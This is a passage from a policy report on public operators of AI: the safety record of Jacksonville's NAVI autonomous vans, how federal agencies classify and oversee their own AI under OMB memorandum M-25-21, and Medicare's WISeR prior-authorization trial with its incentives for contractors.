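Florida's attorney general subpoenaed JTA at the end of September, and JTA promised to cooperate fully (Minor, 2026, *JTA receives subpoena from Florida Attorney General amid $40M budget shortfall*). The subpoena covers a range of financial records, including statements about NAVI's ridership that could affect state funding, according to Kea Wilson. In November the local state attorney issued a separate criminal subpoena for messages between JTA's leaders about bonuses and company credit cards, according to Action News Jax's *JTA Shakeup* (2026). A subpoena demands evidence and doesn't establish wrongdoing. As reported, neither subpoena concerns the safety of the vans.

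The outsiders who have looked hardest at NAVI's records are a television station, an auditor and prosecutors, all looking for wasted money. The hard stops would interest a vehicle-safety regulator more, but the people who could explain them may be among those losing their jobs.

### What 61,000 miles can prove

Suppose JTA's safety claim is completely accurate. It still allows for a fairly dangerous system. If a van causes incidents at an average rate of *r* per mile, and the rate stays the same, the chance of seeing none in *n* miles is

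e^(−rn)

If *r* were about 3/61,000, or one incident every 20,000 miles, the system would have about a 5% chance of completing the 61,000 miles of NAVI's first year without an incident. Only higher rates are hard to reconcile with JTA's figures. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the upper limit is about three divided by the number of trials.

Human drivers have serious crashes far less often than once every 20,000 miles. In the federal government's air-bag fleet of the 1980s, ordinary employees drove about 250 million miles and had 126 crashes severe enough to set off the air bag, or about one every 2 million miles. To show with the same confidence that its vans were no worse, JTA would need about 6 million miles without such a crash, which would take nearly a century at 61,000 miles a year. Showing the same for deaths, using the 2019 national rate of 1.1 per 100 million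 miles, would take more than 4,000 years.

The comparison isn't exact. The Tempos drove on highways and at night, while NAVI's vans drive slowly around downtown on weekdays, so they should have fewer severe crashes. JTA's announcement also doesn't define "safety incident", which may include events much milder than a crash that sets off an air bag. If it does, JTA's clean record is more impressive than it looks here.

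The attendant's presence also weakens the evidence. A careful person in the driver's seat will take over before most crashes, so the 61,000 miles tested the software and the attendant together. JTA could have made the same announcement even if the attendant had braked ten times to stop the software from hitting a cyclist.

The phrase "caused by" is also a problem, because if a van braked for no reason and the car behind ran into it, JTA could blame the other driver and count no incident. NHTSA's crash-reporting order uses a wider test and counts a vehicle as involved if its steering or braking contributed to a crash, or if someone alleges that it did. The air-bag figures include crashes regardless of who was to blame. A fair comparison would need the same count for NAVI, which JTA's announcement doesn't give.

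The passenger numbers are no more conclusive, because NAVI carried so few people. Even if none of its 15,200 passengers had been hurt, a stronger claim than JTA made, the risk could still be as high as one injury in every 5,000 trips. The vans also carried only about one passenger for every four autonomous miles, so many of their hard stops may have happened with no passengers aboard.

### A reversing pickup in Gothenburg

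In Sweden, the shuttle operator Keolis sent the transport agency, Transportstyrelsen, a report describing a minor collision in some detail. On June 4, 2021, a driverless shuttle was travelling at about 10 mph through Lindholmen, a district of Gothenburg, when a pickup truck reversed out of a parking space and hit it. The truck's tow hook dented the shuttle near its rear door and made a hole in the body. The safety driver had stopped the shuttle by hand. Nobody was hurt, and the truck's driver accepted responsibility. The Machine Record's *A reversing pickup hit Keolis's Navya autonomous shuttle* summarises the report.

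This collision left only a small dent, but Keolis also ran the shuttle that a reversing truck hit in Las Vegas in 2017. In both collisions, a human driver backed into a slow vehicle, perhaps expecting it to get out of the way as a person would. Under JTA's wording, neither would count against the shuttle, because the other driver was at fault. A regulator with both reports might still ask whether shuttles should sound a horn or back away when a truck reverses towards them.

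Two collisions are too few to show how common the problem is, but they suggest a test that any manufacturer could run in an empty parking lot with a pickup truck. It is unclear whether Transportstyrelsen changed any of its requirements because of the Gothenburg report. But the agency knew the speed, location and damage, and what the safety driver did, in an accident that a city could easily have treated only as an insurance claim.

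### Counting the things that happen often

Small pilots are much better at measuring common events. Suppose NAVI's attendants had to take over once every 50 miles. They would have taken over about 1,200 times in the first year, enough for JTA to estimate the rate to within about 6%. Each month the vans drive roughly 5,000 autonomous miles, so the attendants would take over about 100 times. If a software update cut this to 50 the next month, the drop would be far too large to explain by chance.

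One city can also measure hard stops, missed bus stops and the minutes an attendant spends helping a passenger in a wheelchair, because these events happen often enough. Regulators could use each measure in a rule. JTA's anniversary announcement gives none of these numbers. It mentions more than 80 detours, but not how many the vans drove by themselves.

These counts have limits too. Some attendants are more nervous than others, and a fall in takeovers might mean only that attendants have become more trusting. A system can also get better at ordinary driving without getting better at handling the rare situation that kills someone. Still, a regulator that knew how often the vans braked unnecessarily would be far better informed than one that knew only that they had caused no incidents.

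Pooling data across cities would help with rarer events. Ten cities with services as large as NAVI would together drive about 610,000 miles a year. If they had no serious crashes, they could rule out a rate worse than about one in 200,000 miles after the first year, and a rate worse than the air-bag fleet's after about ten years. This works only if the cities all run much the same software for that long, and Oxa's departure suggests they might not.

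In September 2026, the same month that JTA announced its suspension, the Department of Transportation awarded $25 million for the next pilot, which will run driverless shuttles in downtown Chattanooga, Tennessee (Roman, 2026, *USDOT Announces Rail Vehicle Replacement Grants, Chattanooga AV Shuttle Funding*). As a condition of the grant, the department could require monthly public counts of takeovers, hard stops, falls and all collisions, regardless of fault, broken down by software version. A clerk could compile most of these from the vans' logs and the attendants' shift notes, and NHTSA would get the data without waiting for someone to be hospitalized.

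## Do agencies follow the rules for their own AI?

Federal agencies have had to publish information about their own AI for several years. Since April 2026, they have also had to test and monitor their riskiest systems or stop using them. Each agency largely decides for itself whether it has complied, so the record is fairly direct evidence of how government operators behave when they check themselves.

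### From a list to a deadline

President Trump created the inventories by executive order in December 2020. *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* (Das, Vashistha and colleagues, 2026) notes that researchers had counted 157 uses of AI that year, at 64 of the 142 agencies they examined. Congress made the yearly public inventories a legal requirement in the Advancing American AI Act of 2022, according to the federal technology news site FedScoop.

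In 2023 GAO reviewed 20 of the early AI inventories and found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15 of them. The Small Business Administration (SBA) published no inventory for 2021 through 2024, according to MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns*, although it had used machine learning to look for fraud in pandemic loans since 2021.

Listing an AI system in an inventory doesn't oblige an agency to do anything about it. In March 2024, under President Biden, OMB added duties for "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI in memorandum M-24-10. In April 2025 Trump's OMB replaced it with M-25-21, which merged the two labels into "high-impact" and kept many of the duties. The inventory questionnaire changed more. In 2025 OMB dropped its 2024 questions about whether agencies told people about the AI, let them opt out, and looked for differences in performance between demographic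 groups.

M-25-21 also covers independent regulators such as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which the 2020 order had left out. M-25-21 gave agencies 365 days to put the required practices in place. From April 3, 2026, an agency had to "safely discontinue" any high-impact use that did not follow them.

### How a use becomes high-impact

Suppose a federal benefits office wants a model that flags possibly fraudulent claims. Its staff first check the memorandum's list of 15 kinds of AI presumed to be high-impact. The list includes fraud detection in government services, medical diagnosis, face recognition in law enforcement, screening of job applicants, and control of vehicles that could seriously injure someone.

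The office can still avoid the label by concluding that the model's output is not a "principal basis" for any decision that significantly affects people's rights or safety. It might argue that a caseworker opens every flagged file and decides on the evidence inside. An official must then explain this conclusion in writing to the agency's Chief AI Officer, who can overrule it and must show the explanation to OMB on request. The agency must also publish a summary, as far as the law allows.

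A model that flags claims for investigation can affect the outcome even when a caseworker decides the case, because people whose claims it doesn't flag may never be investigated. Das and colleagues found that agencies classed almost half of their tools for sorting cases in this way as high-impact, and excluded the rest on the grounds that a person makes the final decision.

The memorandum partly supports both sides. It says a use can be high-impact whether or not a human oversees it, but a footnote adds that AI can be part of a sensitive process without being a principal basis for the result. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, said in FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* that whether AI is a principal basis "can be really hard to tell". She thought it would be much easier to ask whether the AI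 was part of the decision-making process at all.

### The seven required practices

If the model is high-impact, the office has to adopt seven minimum practices. Most of them leave it room for judgment.

| Practice | What the agency must do | What it can decide for itself |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Testing before launch | Test for expected real-world results and plan how to reduce risks | What result is good enough |
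| Impact assessment | Record the purpose, data, costs and likely effects on privacy and civil rights | Which of its own employees reviews the assessment, as long as the reviewer did not help develop the system |
| Monitoring | Look for worse performance and harm after launch | How much testing and human review is "feasible" |
| Training | Teach staff to interpret the output and act on it | How often |
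| Human oversight | Provide suitable oversight and a fail-safe | Whether a fail-safe is "practicable" |
| Appeals | Offer a timely human review and a chance to appeal | When an appeal is "appropriate" |
| Feedback | Let users and the public comment | When to ask |

Someone must also sign the impact assessment to accept the remaining risk. The Office of Management and Budget encourages agencies to give this job to an official accountable for the system's "mission outcome". That official probably knows the system well, but also needs it to succeed. In the benefits office, the manager who has promised to reduce fraud could be the one who decides that the model's false accusations are acceptable.

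### One official who promotes, checks and excuses

The Chief AI Officer has the same problem across the whole agency, because this official both promotes AI and oversees its risks. The officer also keeps the inventory and sets up the process for deciding which uses are high-impact.

The officer can also waive one or more of the practices for a particular use by finding in writing that following them would increase risks overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". A small pilot is exempt without a waiver once the officer has certified it, though the agency should still apply the practices where it can.

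Waivers have some safeguards. The officer can't delegate the decision, must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days and must renew it every year. A public summary should also follow. An officer who grants a bad waiver is therefore easy to identify. But no outside body has to agree beforehand, and OMB is not neutral, since it wrote M-25-21 to speed up the government's use of AI.

This arrangement already existed under the Biden rules. FedScoop reported that Homeland Security's chief AI officer at the time, Eric Hysen, said he had "reviewed and approved each use case" and had not needed to issue any waivers. That may reflect careful preparation, but nobody outside the department had to confirm it.

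### Why the growth figures differ

OMB's combined files list 710 AI uses for 2023, 2,133 for 2024 and 3,611 for 2025. The 2025 total is about 69% higher than the 2024 total, but some news reports put the growth at 105%, which would mean a 2024 total of about 1,760. The Federation of American Scientists described the 2024 inventories as containing "more than 1,700" uses, so the 105% figure probably comes from an early count that OMB later raised.

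Some of the growth comes from better reporting. NASA's list grew from 18 uses to 425, but the agency told FedScoop that this reflected changes in what it reported, mainly the addition of research projects, and not a major change in its use of AI. Without NASA, the government's total rose by about 51%. The lists also include systems that agencies are still planning or have retired.

Agencies classed 445 entries on the 2025 list as high-impact, or 12%. On the 2024 list, roughly 340 entries, or about 16%, were rights- or safety-impacting, so the number rose while the share fell. Agencies put another 110 uses in a new category for AI that they presumed to be high-impact but then decided was not, about one for every four they classed as high-impact.

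### Following the same systems from year to year

These totals can't show what happened to any particular system. An agency could drop 50 risky uses from the top category and add 50 others, and the total would stay the same. Das and colleagues therefore tried to match individual systems across successive inventories.

Matching entries between the two files was difficult because the 2024 file had no identification numbers, 704 entries in the 2025 file had none, and agencies often renamed their systems. The researchers first linked entries whose numbers or titles matched. For the rest, a program scored how similar the titles, descriptions and offices were, and proposed the best set of pairs. One of the researchers then reviewed the most likely pairs by hand, because real and false matches could have similar scores. Two entries for a tool called Taxpayer 90 were a real match and scored 0.51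 out of 1, while a climate tool and an unrelated Homeland Security tool scored 0.48.

The method linked 1,332 uses between 2024 and 2025. Of these, 272 had been rights- or safety-impacting in 2024.

| Category in 2025 | Number of the 272 | Did the agency have to give a reason? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High-impact | 228 | No |
| Presumed high-impact, but determined not to be | 16 | Yes |
| Not high-impact | 28 | No |

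Forty-four systems, or about one in six, left the top category and no longer had to report on testing, monitoring or appeals. Agencies gave no reason for 18 of the 28 that went straight to "not high-impact". The questionnaire made this easier than moving a system to the middle category, which required a written justification.

Systems also moved into the top category. Of 1,045 linked uses that were in neither risk category in 2024, 902 became "not high-impact" in 2025. At most 94 of the remaining 143 can have moved to the middle category, which held only 110 uses, 16 of them from the top category. That leaves at least 49 others, so unless agencies left many of them unclassified, at least as many systems probably entered the top category as left it. The 44 departures are worrying mainly because agencies properly explained so few of them.

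The study also found little evidence of training. Agencies reported that they had established training for the people who operate the systems in only 18.1% of deployed high-impact uses. That share is low partly because the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) left the question blank for all of its systems. The published numbers imply that agencies reported training for about 41 of 227 uses, and that VA had about 94 of the 227. Without VA, the share would be about 31%. The Justice Department answered "in progress" for all of its systems.

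The researchers read what agencies wrote about themselves and did not observe anyone using the systems. An agency may train its staff well but fill in forms badly, or the reverse. The researchers also couldn't match about 70 of the riskier entries from 2024 to entries in 2025, and agencies may have retired those systems, renamed them or left them out. OMB changed the definition between the two years, so a system could lose its higher-risk label without anybody trying to avoid the rules.

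### A people-search tool at the Justice Department

LexisNexis Accurint is a commercial product that investigators use to search public records about people. In 2024 the Justice Department classified it as rights-impacting, so the department had to say whether it had done an impact assessment, but it left the answer blank.

In 2025 the department described Accurint's outputs in the same words but moved the tool to the middle category, on the grounds that its output is not a principal basis for significant decisions. The question about an impact assessment then no longer applied, so the public record never showed whether the department had done one.

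The department may have been right about Accurint, since an investigator who finds an address in a database will usually check it before going there. But the department gave the same sentence for all 32 of its systems in this category, so outsiders can't tell whether it considered how investigators use Accurint.

PATTERN, a tool that scores how likely prisoners are to reoffend, appears twice in the Justice Department's 2025 inventory. The department's Office of Justice Programs classed it as high-impact, but the Federal Bureau of Prisons did not. The disagreement suggests that the label can depend on which office assigns it.

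The same was true of the answers more generally. Das and colleagues compared the answers to four questions that agencies had to complete for the same systems in both years. Justice accounted for 89% of the newly filled answers, and VA for 84% of those that disappeared. In 2024, for example, VA listed race, age and income among the inputs to a score that predicts patients' need for care. A year later it left the question blank, with no sign that the score had changed.

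### April 3, 2026

FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done to meet the AI risk management deadline. The agencies dealt with it in several ways, according to the replies and updated inventories described in FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*.

| Response | Examples |
| --- | --- |
| Completed the forms | VA, for 90 deployed high-impact uses |
| Stopped or withdrew uses | Labor said it had paused or ended any that fell short, and NASA said it had removed them. VA retired four or moved them back to development |
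| Removed the high-impact label | Energy, for two Microsoft Copilot products at Oak Ridge National Laboratory; the Environmental Protection Agency, for a records system |
| Left some practices unfinished | NASA had no completed independent review of its one high-impact use. State listed no appeal process for either of its two |
| Published no update | Transportation, Commerce, Justice, Health and Human Services, and Homeland Security |

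Removing a high-impact label can be justified. Copilot mostly helps office workers draft and summarise documents, and labelling it high-impact everywhere would overload reviewers with paperwork. Whether the label is warranted at Oak Ridge depends on how staff there use Copilot, because the same assistant can write meeting notes or summarise a disciplinary case.

The one waiver that FedScoop described was for a tool that searches documents for past lessons at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The Energy Department waived the tool's independent review, even though it classed the tool as not high-impact and so didn't need a waiver. Waivers may be rare because agencies have easier options. A waiver requires the Chief AI Officer to sign a finding and report it to OMB, while an agency can avoid the practices altogether by deciding that a system is not high-impact.

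The Transportation Department was among the agencies without an update. This is awkward because the department includes NHTSA, which fines companies for late crash reports, while M-25-21 sets no fine for agencies whose inventories are late.

### Homeland Security's late update

When the deadline passed, Homeland Security had been in a partial shutdown for more than 50 days, but it had known the date for a year. It did not publish its updated AI inventory until July. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) compared the update with the January version.

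The department had filled in most of the missing safety information for its more than 50 high-impact uses. It had also retired Hurricane Score without saying why. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had used the score since 2019 to rate, from one to five, how likely immigrants were to disappear while their cases were pending. In the 2024 inventory, the department had listed false positives and bias as risks of the score. The 2025 entry, made before the retirement, listed only false positives and replaced the mention of an appeal process with a statement that the law did not allow appeals.

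Other changes look worse. Customs and Border Protection reclassified an identity-checking app for travelers as less risky without giving a reason, and deleted the safety information it had supplied. ICE moved a license plate reader back to "pilot" status, although the tool had been in operation since September 2025, and deleted its safety entries too. A pilot is exempt only if it is limited in scale and duration. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, complained that the department's record on a system shrinks whenever it decides the system is less risky.

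The update also showed that ICE had been using a high-impact translation tool since June 2025, although the January inventory listed it as not yet deployed. Bowman praised the new entry as a good disclosure, but it came a year late. Until then, someone who had struggled with a bad translation in an immigration interview could not have learned from the inventory that ICE was using AI.

In October, Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) argued in *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* that DHS and ICE had failed to meet even the administration's minimal standards. But DHS's narrow view of what counts as risky predates this administration. Just Security, which published their article, had carried a similar complaint about DHS's inventory under the Biden rules.

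### How the personnel office reads the rules

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal hiring policy, wants to cut the average time agencies take to hire someone from 87 days to 80. OPM's *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee* says agencies were avoiding AI because they were "overly cautious" about the high-impact label.

On August 27, 2026, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) sent agencies a memorandum, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (2026), with its interpretation of M-25-21. OPM concluded that AI is generally not high-impact when it is used to draft job announcements, help officials evaluate applicants, check files before a job offer, or analyse past hiring. Even AI that scores and ranks candidates can, under certain conditions, not count as high-impact.

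To keep the use from being classified as high-impact, an official must review the applicant's documents independently and reach a conclusion that the documents justify by themselves. If officials just approve what the AI proposes, OPM says the use is high-impact, regardless of the written procedure. OPM's appendix includes model wording for these decisions and for a waiver.

I think the conditions remove much of the reason for using the AI. Suppose 300 people apply for a job, and reading each file takes ten minutes. An official who reads every file needs 50 hours, with or without a summary. An official who reads only the AI's summaries, which take a minute each, needs five hours. The agency saves the 45 hours only if the official skips the reading that keeps the tool outside the rules. An agency could compromise, for example by having the official read the full file only when the AI recommends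 rejection, but a manager under pressure to hire faster will be tempted to skip more of the reading.

In FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal* (2026), Quinn Anex-Ries, also of the Center for Democracy & Technology, welcomed OPM's clearer instructions. But he worried that AI that summarises and recommends candidates could strongly influence who gets the job without having to be tested or monitored. He noted that the label requiring these checks doesn't forbid a tool's use, which OPM's memorandum also states.

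OPM has a stake in this too. It oversees how agencies hire and advises them on when hiring AI needs safeguards. It also supplies them with hiring software, including USA Staffing and USAJOBS, is adding AI features to it, and wants agencies to adopt such AI. OPM says that it consulted OMB, that its views are not official OMB decisions, and that each agency must still decide for itself.

In July, a month before the memorandum, Homeland Security retired an AI tool for screening résumés that ICE had launched in January and classed as high-impact. If ICE brought back a similar tool, it could now cite OPM to argue that the high-impact label didn't apply.

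### What auditors found

Inspectors general, who investigate agencies from within but also report to Congress, don't have to accept an agency's classification of its own AI. In September 2026, the inspector general of the Small Business Administration (SBA) described a $300,000 pilot with the software company Palantir to detect fraud in pandemic loans. The project was missing from the SBA's AI inventory. The inspector general believed it was high-impact, but managers disagreed, even though the model could flag loans as fraudulent, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026).

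The managers' position is hard to reconcile with M-25-21, whose list includes fraud detection. They might have had a better case for exempting the project as a pilot, though agencies must still list pilots. The SBA accepted all six of the inspector general's recommendations, including a better process for identifying high-impact AI. GAO had already told the SBA to set up procedures for its inventory, and a House committee had advanced a bill requiring an annual report on the agency's AI.

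Auditors had found similar weaknesses at Homeland Security. In a 2024 audit, GAO found that one of the two cybersecurity systems in the department's AI inventory was not AI, and recommended that the department verify its entries. The department's inspector general later criticised it for relying on AI vendors' assessments of their own products, according to Biometric Update's *DHS struggles to implement AI strategy amid federal policy shifts*.

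These audits are the strongest outside check on the inventories, because auditors can ask for documents the public never sees. But auditors can only review documents that exist. The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* explains that using an AI platform does not by itself create a federal record. Whether an agency must keep an AI summary depends partly on whether it relied on the summary to make a decision. An agency that says it never relied on the AI may therefore have less reason to keep the evidence needed to check that claim.

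### Who has time to check?

Most of the exemptions in this section assume that a person actually reviews the AI's work. In October 2026 Rudolf Rojas, an information technology manager at the Agriculture Department, told a conference that always keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" because, after cuts, "we just don't have the resources anymore". *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* (Will, 2026) also quotes an adviser at Customs and Border Protection who still wants people involved.

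Rojas did want to give AI agents few privileges and monitor them continuously. He works on computer security, and his remark may not apply to decisions about farmers' benefits. But the same problem appears in the inventories. Agencies give offices "already operating lean" and staff overwhelmed by documents as reasons for adopting AI. Those offices are the least likely to have someone with time to read the whole file. In its 2025 questionnaire, OMB no longer asked whether a system could act without direct human involvement.

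Rojas also said he partly disagreed with giving AI companies "free rein", and pointed to railroads and nuclear energy as examples of good regulation. He is only one official speaking at one conference, but he runs AI for a government and wants stronger rules for the companies that make it. The second view would predict the opposite.

### Did the rules change anything?

The first evidence that agencies followed the rules is that some of them stopped using certain systems. Between the January inventories and July, VA withdrew four high-impact uses, State retired one and Homeland Security retired three. Labor and NASA said they had stopped others. The eight that can be counted are under 2% of the 445, but one of them had scored immigrants for seven years. VA also filled in its missing answers, and the Transportation Security Administration reclassified one of its tools as high-impact. I doubt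 that all of this would have happened within a few months without a deadline.

It is harder to show that the rules made any system safer. None of these agencies published a test result that led it to withdraw a system. The agency may have retired Hurricane Score because the system was unfair, didn't work, or was no longer used. Nor can a reader tell from a completed form whether the agency assessed the system carefully.

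The evidence that agencies grade themselves leniently is also mixed. At least five uses lost the high-impact label between January and July, fewer than the eight that agencies withdrew. Some of the downgrades, such as Copilot's, were reasonable. But agencies made most decisions to keep systems out of the high-impact category earlier, in the January inventories. The Justice Department's repeated sentence and the 18 unexplained cases in those inventories look more like an effort to finish the paperwork than a judgment about risk.

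This fits Konisky and Teodoro's finding about missed water samples. An agency that ignores M-25-21 faces no fine. It risks only embarrassment or trouble with OMB, which it can often avoid by relabeling the AI system.

But, as with Wilson and Rachal's examples, there is no private-sector comparison. Banks and private employers don't have to publish a list of their AI systems showing which safety checks are missing, and if they did, their lists might look no better.

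Das and colleagues suggest requiring agencies to give a reason, with evidence, whenever they move a system into or out of the top category. This would take little effort and would have exposed the weakest of the 44 cases. But the operator would still judge the reason unless an inspector general or OMB checked a sample.

### Could a regulator use the inventories?

If the first view is right, the officials who regulate private AI should be learning from these 3,611 uses. I know of no regulator that has used the inventories to write or enforce a rule for private companies. Researchers, journalists, advocacy groups and Congress's auditors have clearly used them.

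The inventory's contents may be one reason. The 2025 inventory has 36 fields, but none for an error rate or a count of people harmed. Agencies report whether they tested a high-impact system, but not the results.

VA's AI inventory includes software that helps doctors review colonoscopies and breast exams. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates much software of this kind as medical devices, whoever buys it. VA could tell the FDA how often the software missed a growth that a doctor later found, and whether misses became more common after an update. But the inventory records that VA uses the software, who sold it, and whether VA says it has a process for monitoring it.

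A regulator that suspected a fault in one vendor's product could still search the inventory for agencies that use it and ask them for their test results. M-25-21 requires those agencies to have results for every deployed high-impact use, except pilots and uses with waivers, and it doesn't prohibit regulators from asking for them.

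## What happens when an agency regulates what it runs?

A vehicle-safety official who wants to learn from Jacksonville's vans has to ask another body for its records. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) can use its own. It runs Medicare, the US public health insurance for people over 65 or with disabilities, and limits how private insurers may use AI to refuse care to Medicare patients. In January 2026 it began paying companies to use AI in its own reviews of whether to cover care.

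### The rules for insurers

About half of the 67 million people in Medicare have traditional Medicare, which the government administers, according to the USC Schaeffer Center. The rest have Medicare Advantage plans, which private companies run. These insurers often require prior authorization, meaning they will pay for a treatment only if the doctor gets approval first, whereas traditional Medicare rarely required it.

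In February 2024 CMS explained to insurers what its new coverage rules meant for AI, in *Frequently Asked Questions related to Coverage Criteria and Utilization Management Requirements* (2024). An insurer may use software to help make coverage decisions, but has to base them on the patient's own history, the doctor's recommendations and the clinical notes. If a program predicts that a patient will need 14 days in a nursing facility, for example, the insurer can't stop paying on day 15 until someone has reassessed the patient.

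In November 2024, under President Biden, CMS proposed going further, with rules against discrimination by AI in these decisions and more detailed reporting of denials. The final rule of April 2025 left both out, as Patil and Graham describe in *The Trump Administration's First Regulatory Action on Medicare Advantage*, though CMS said it would keep considering whether AI needed more rules.

Less than three months later, CMS announced the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction model, or WISeR. This six-year trial brings prior authorization to traditional Medicare in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. It covers more than a dozen kinds of treatment that CMS considers prone to waste or fraud, including steroid injections for back pain and implanted nerve stimulators. In each state, one technology company handles the requests.

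Yaver (2026) points out in *Fraud Prevention or Administrative Burden?* that the announcement came within days of CMS celebrating private insurers' pledge to reduce prior authorization. A CMS spokesperson told KFF Health News that both efforts "serve the same goal of protecting patients and Medicare dollars".

### The two sets of rules compared

CMS set out the trial's terms in its *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications (RFA)* (2025). For insurers, the table also uses Whiteford, Taylor & Preston's *New CMS Guidance on Use of Algorithms and AI in Prior Authorizations* for the review of denials and Undark (2026) for the deadlines.

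| Question | Private insurers | WISeR contractors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What may AI do? | Assist with decisions, with the insurer responsible for the result | Approve requests without a clinician's review |
| Who reviews a denial? | A physician or other suitable health professional, if the denial is about medical necessity | A clinician with relevant expertise |
| Which criteria apply? | Medicare's, or the insurer's own published criteria where Medicare's are incomplete | Medicare's national and local criteria |
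| What about bias? | Insurers should check a tool for bias before using it | Contractors must obey discrimination law, but CMS's performance measures don't compare groups of patients |
| How fast must a decision be? | 72 hours if urgent, otherwise seven days | Three days for a first decision, under the New Jersey agreement |
| Who sees the figures? | The public sees overall denial rates | Contractors follow the applicable disclosure rules and give CMS more detail, including how often they reverse themselves |

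CMS didn't set an easier rule for its own trial than for insurers on the most important point, human review of every denial. It also asks its contractors for some information that it doesn't routinely get from insurers. Insurers publish figures combined across all services, which can hide a high denial rate for one treatment. CMS needs separate figures for each service from its contractors because it calculates their pay service by service.

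The bias row is less reassuring. CMS warned insurers in 2024 that AI could worsen discrimination. An obvious response would have been to measure denials by race, age and disability in a trial CMS controlled.

### How the contractors earn their money

CMS pays each contractor a share of what Medicare doesn't spend. CMS describes the formula in words, but for a denial that stands it amounts to

payment = s × P × (1 − b) × q

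P is the average amount Medicare paid on claims involving that treatment in the region over the previous year, adjusted for current prices. CMS subtracts b, the share of such claims that Medicare's ordinary contractors already denied as unnecessary, because the new contractor didn't cause those savings. The contractor gets a percentage, s, of the rest, adjusted each year by q for the quality of its work.

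The request for applications doesn't specify s. If s were 10%, b were 3% and the average claim were $1,000, the contractor would earn $97 for a denial, before the quality adjustment, and nothing for an approval.

CMS built in several protections. A contractor is paid only once in 120 days for the same patient, treatment and doctor, however many times it refuses the request. It gets nothing if it approves a resubmitted request, and it must return the money if the doctor treats the patient anyway and wins an appeal. CMS also says in its FAQ that contractors bear the cost of handling unlimited resubmissions, which gives them a reason to decide correctly the first time.

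That is true when the doctor keeps contesting the denial, but if the doctor or patient gives up, the contractor keeps the $97 whether or not the denial was right. If reviewing a borderline case and handling any later dispute cost the contractor an extra $30, it would profit from denying such cases unless doctors got more than about 69% of the denials overturned. Only the quality adjustment, which depends partly on audits of the contractor's decisions, directly penalises a wrong denial that nobody challenges. How well this works depends on how many cases CMS audits and how far q can fall, and the request for applications doesn't give numbers for either.

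According to GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), CMS pays Medicare's ordinary claims contractors for the cost of their reviews, so they have no similar reason to prefer a denial. It notes that some other Medicare auditors earn a share of what they recover, but they examine claims only after the patient has been treated and Medicare has paid.

The incentive in WISeR is closer to a private insurer's. Medicare pays an insurer a set amount for each member, so the insurer also gains by refusing care. CMS has spent years writing rules to limit that incentive, but it hired companies for WISeR on terms that create a similar one.

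### The first months

Technical problems delayed WISeR's start by two weeks, to January 15. By February, CMS was sending its contractors warning letters, which Hanson describes in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*.

In New Jersey, 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days. The Arizona contractor, Zyter, hadn't sent any decision letters. In Ohio, Innovaccer missed even the extended deadline for opening its online portal, and CMS threatened to withhold its pay. In Washington, doctors received blank or incomplete letters from Virtix Health, and CMS wrote of "denial patterns that raise questions" about whether the company was following the programme's guidance.

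Genzeon, the New Jersey company, accepted full responsibility and said it had fixed most of the causes. Zyter blamed a compressed start and said the faults hadn't affected its clinical reviews. The released records contain no written replies from the other two companies.

Most of these are failures of administration, not of AI. A regulator should care about the difference, even if a patient waiting for an injection may not. The lesson from New Jersey is about how much staff and testing a company needs before it starts taking requests, and it would apply equally to a company that used no AI.

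In Texas, the contractor Cohere Health initially approved about 62% of requests, and 84% after physicians reviewed the rest, according to Washington Post figures cited in the Medicare Policy Initiative's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination*. Physicians therefore approved about 22 of every 38 requests that had initially failed, which suggests that human review matters a great deal, at least in Texas. Private insurers often approve more than 90% of requests, but they cover a much wider range of treatments, so the comparison doesn't show that WISeR is stricter.

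The trial clearly reduced treatment. Researchers at Brown University and the University of Minnesota compared health records from the six states with those from the rest of the country. *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (Brown University School of Public Health, 2026) reports that in the first half of 2026, patients in the six states had 15% fewer steroid injections for back pain than expected from the trend elsewhere, and nearly 20% fewer of the other targeted treatments. The gap narrowed after the first three months.

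Treatments outside the trial showed no significant change, which makes it more likely that WISeR caused the drop. The records also include patients who aren't in Medicare, as Levin-Scherz (2026) notes in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care*. If doctors changed nothing for those patients, the drop among people subject to WISeR must have been larger than 15 or 20%.

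Hannah Neprash, who led the study, said it can't yet show whether the care patients didn't receive was wasteful or necessary. Doctors may have stopped requesting some of it, so the fall in treatment doesn't measure how often contractors refused. The payment formula gives contractors nothing for care that doctors never requested.

### Was the care worth having?

CMS has a reasonable case for trying a program like WISeR. An unnecessary operation can injure a patient as well as waste money. Medicare's payment advisers estimated that traditional Medicare spent between $1.9 billion and $5.8 billion on low-value care in 2022. CMS also points to its earlier use of prior authorization for repeated ambulance trips, where an evaluation found no rise in emergency visits, hospital stays or deaths. But Medicare's ordinary contractors usually handle such requests, and their pay doesn't depend on denials.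 The ambulance results therefore support prior authorization much more strongly than they support WISeR's way of paying for it.

The savings may also be small. KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model* predicted a modest effect in the first year. Most of the spending the model covers is for skin substitutes for wounds, and that spending has risen mainly because of higher prices, which prior authorization doesn't change.

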